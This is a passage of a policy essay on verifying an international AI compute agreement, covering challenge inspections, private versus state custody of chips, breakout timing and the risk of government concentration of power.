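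Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run between visits.

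The figures describe what states agreed to, not how often inspectors caught violators. Still, they suggest that the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which member states do the monitoring, suits an agreement between the United States and China better than one with a hundred members. A neutral institution can coordinate the visits, and its findings are harder for an accused government to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

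The web version of the draft gives challenge inspections to an international agency. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, they work as follows:

1. A member state, or the agency's own analysts, present credible information about dangerous AI activity.
2. A majority of the agency's executive council approves the inspection.
3. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave.
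4. The inspectors come from lists prepared in advance. Both the host and any state that requested the visit must approve the team.
5. The inspectors report only what is relevant to the treaty.

The 24-hour limit is short by the standards of arms control. The chemical-weapons treaty gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. A government could hardly remove 20,000 H100s, in 2,500 heavy servers, within 24 hours while officials searched every lorry, so a challenge inspection would be a good way to confirm a hidden data centre.

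An inspection prompted by an alarm would be a poor way to catch forbidden training, because the site's chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before the inspectors got in. Staff could then erase the logs and either leave the finished model on the site's storage or carry it out on a small drive that searchers might miss. At a declared site, inspectors would need records from taps or sensors that were running before anyone raised the alarm.

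The voting rule could also be an obstacle. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the executive council initially consists of the United States and China. If a council of two used the majority rule in Article X, either government could block an inspection of its own sites by voting against it. Article X also limits inspections to 20 a year in any country, unless the council changes the limit. At that rate, inspecting 200 suspicious buildings in one country would take ten years.

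Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in monitoring data, such as unexplained power use, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation first. This would help at declared sites and wherever the agency receives electricity data. It would help less with a secret site on a military base that has its own power station.

Intelligence is probably the best source on secret sites. Arms-control treaties call satellites, intercepted signals and similar sources *national technical means*. Under Article X, members must use these means, and must not interfere with one another's or deliberately conceal violations from them. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten promises of non-interference and all seven bans on concealment appeared in agreements between two states. A worldwide treaty with such clauses would be new.

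The ban on concealment would put some limits on state custody. A government could still have a secret data centre for permitted work, but it could not legally bury the building to hide a violation from satellites. To tell these cases apart, verifiers would have to establish why a building was buried, which would be harder than detecting the excavation.

### Whether a private operator is an independent witness

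A private data centre usually leaves records with several organisations. The chip maker has sales records, the host has bills, the lender has a list of its collateral and the electricity company has meter readings. A government that wanted to falsify the site's history would need all of them to cooperate, or at least keep quiet. A ministry that bought its own chips, ran them on its own land and generated its own power could hold most of these records itself.

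Companies and their employees sometimes resist or expose what their government is doing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired technician at the American telephone company AT&T, disclosed that the company had been copying internet traffic into a secret room for the National Security Agency. In 2007 and 2008 the internet company Yahoo fought a secret surveillance order in court, under threat of fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost and complied. The public did not learn the details until 2014.

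These cases support both sides of the argument. Yahoo was an independent party that was willing to object, but the law kept it from telling anyone for years, and a training run could be over in days. A foreign verifier would therefore be unwise to treat a company's silence as evidence that its government has kept an agreement. China's intelligence law, which obliges companies to cooperate, makes such silence even less informative.

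Workers at government-run sites can also report violations. Article X protects public officials and contractors as well as company employees if they report a violation in good faith. Member states may not dismiss or prosecute them, confidentiality agreements do not prevent them from reporting, and other members must offer asylum to them and their families. These protections would matter most to someone on a classified project, who otherwise risks prison. But a government running a forbidden project would have little reason to honour the ban on retaliation, so the offer of asylum is probably worth more.

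Separate companies are more useful to a domestic regulator, which can compare their records and prosecute a company that lies to protect a customer. When one ministry runs the whole site, the regulator has fewer records to compare. A government that holds the chips itself can restore some of this separation by having different agencies buy the chips, run the machines and read the power meters. The agencies would still answer to the same leader, who could order all of them to cooperate.

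### How quickly a government could break out

In a *breakout*, a government abandons the rules and tries to finish a forbidden project before others can stop it. How much warning others get depends on how long the government needs to take control of the chips and how long the training takes.

This table shows how long three sites, running at half their rated 8-bit speed, would have to train to reach three thresholds from past rules and proposals. The second row assumes that the 100,000 Blackwell chips the Department of Energy plans for its Argonne laboratory are B200s.

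| Site | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre with 20,000 H100s | 20,000 | 14 hours | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| The planned machine at Argonne | 227,000 | 1.2 hours | 5.2 days | 52 days |
| The Abilene campus | 1.02 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 11.5 days |

A state that already has custody can begin a run as soon as its programmers are ready. If a company owns the chips, the government first has to secure the building, take over the passwords and find engineers to run the machines. If this takes a week, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the site with 20,000 chips would finish in 65 days instead of 58, which makes little difference. At Abilene it would finish in a little over eight days instead of 28 hours, and other governments would have a week to respond.

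That week is an assumption. A company that supported the project could begin training at once, and the government would not need to seize anything. Courts might also act too late. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the government held them for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. The Abilene campus could complete four training runs of 10^27 FLOP in eight weeks.

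If a government redirected a private company's chips, private ownership would probably provide more warning by making the move public than by delaying it. The company's customers would lose their service, its lawyers might go to court and its shareholders would ask questions. A ministry could redirect its own chips without these reactions. But if foreign inspectors were stationed at the site, the government would have to expel or deceive them under either arrangement, and expelling them would be as clear a signal at a ministry as at a company.

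No signal gives much warning at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because even the smallest site in the table could finish a run of that size within 14 hours. Scher and colleagues would let members of the agreement disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort, but a government can hardly detect a breakout, consult its allies and act in that time. A single run at the limit would produce a model no larger than some that already exist, so the more realistic danger is a state that keeps training for weeks. In that case, the number of chips one government holds matters more than who held them on the first day.

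Limits on traffic between groups of chips, or chips that need several countries' approval to keep working, would give more warning time under both arrangements. A limit on the number of chips at each site would too, but inspectors would then have more sites to watch.

### Concentration of power

The strongest political fear about state custody is that a government with most of the chips could use them against its own people. AI could read messages, follow people through camera footage and write propaganda on a scale that used to require thousands of officials. A government that wants such services from private data centres has to find willing companies or pass a law compelling them to cooperate. Under state custody, it could give the work priority on its own machines. The officials who control the chips would also decide whether journalists, opposition parties and critical researchers could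 use AI at all, unless another source of computing power remained.

Private ownership under government oversight also carries this risk. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that leaves chips with their owners, but they concede that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". Inspectors who can see what every large data centre computes, or switch the centres off, have considerable power even if they own none of them. Scher and colleagues think the risk is smaller than under the present course, in which developers race to build systems that could make mass surveillance and repression much easier.

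Supporters of public control reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and voters cannot remove their executives. A public operator answers to a legislature, auditors and, in a democracy, the electorate. The senators who questioned the Department of Energy's new directives could demand answers because its laboratories are public, and they would have less power over a company's internal rules.

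This reply is a good argument for regulating the companies, but a weaker one for putting all the chips under one owner. The five companies compete, and a customer refused by one can try the others. They can lobby the government, but they have no power to arrest their critics. A US government that took custody of every AI chip on its territory at the end of 2025 would have had nearly three times as much computing power as Google, the largest owner, in addition to its police, courts and army.

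The danger therefore depends largely on the size of the takeover. A government that bought a thousand clusters of 100 H100s would hold about 0.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, too little to give it much new power over anyone except the former owners. A public research centre with 100,000 chips would even widen access if it served universities that cannot afford commercial prices. The danger grows as private alternatives disappear, because users the government turns away have no other supplier.

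Congress could limit the danger by dividing control. One agency could run the machines while an independent commission, with guaranteed funding and its own inspectors, decided who may use them. The experience of the nuclear safety board suggests that filling the seats and securing access to information matter more than the formal structure. Four of the board's five seats are empty because the President has not filled them, and the department it oversees decides in practice which documents it sees. A commission for public data centres would need members who stay in office until their successors arrive, and a direct feed from the power meters and job logs that the operator cannot switch off.
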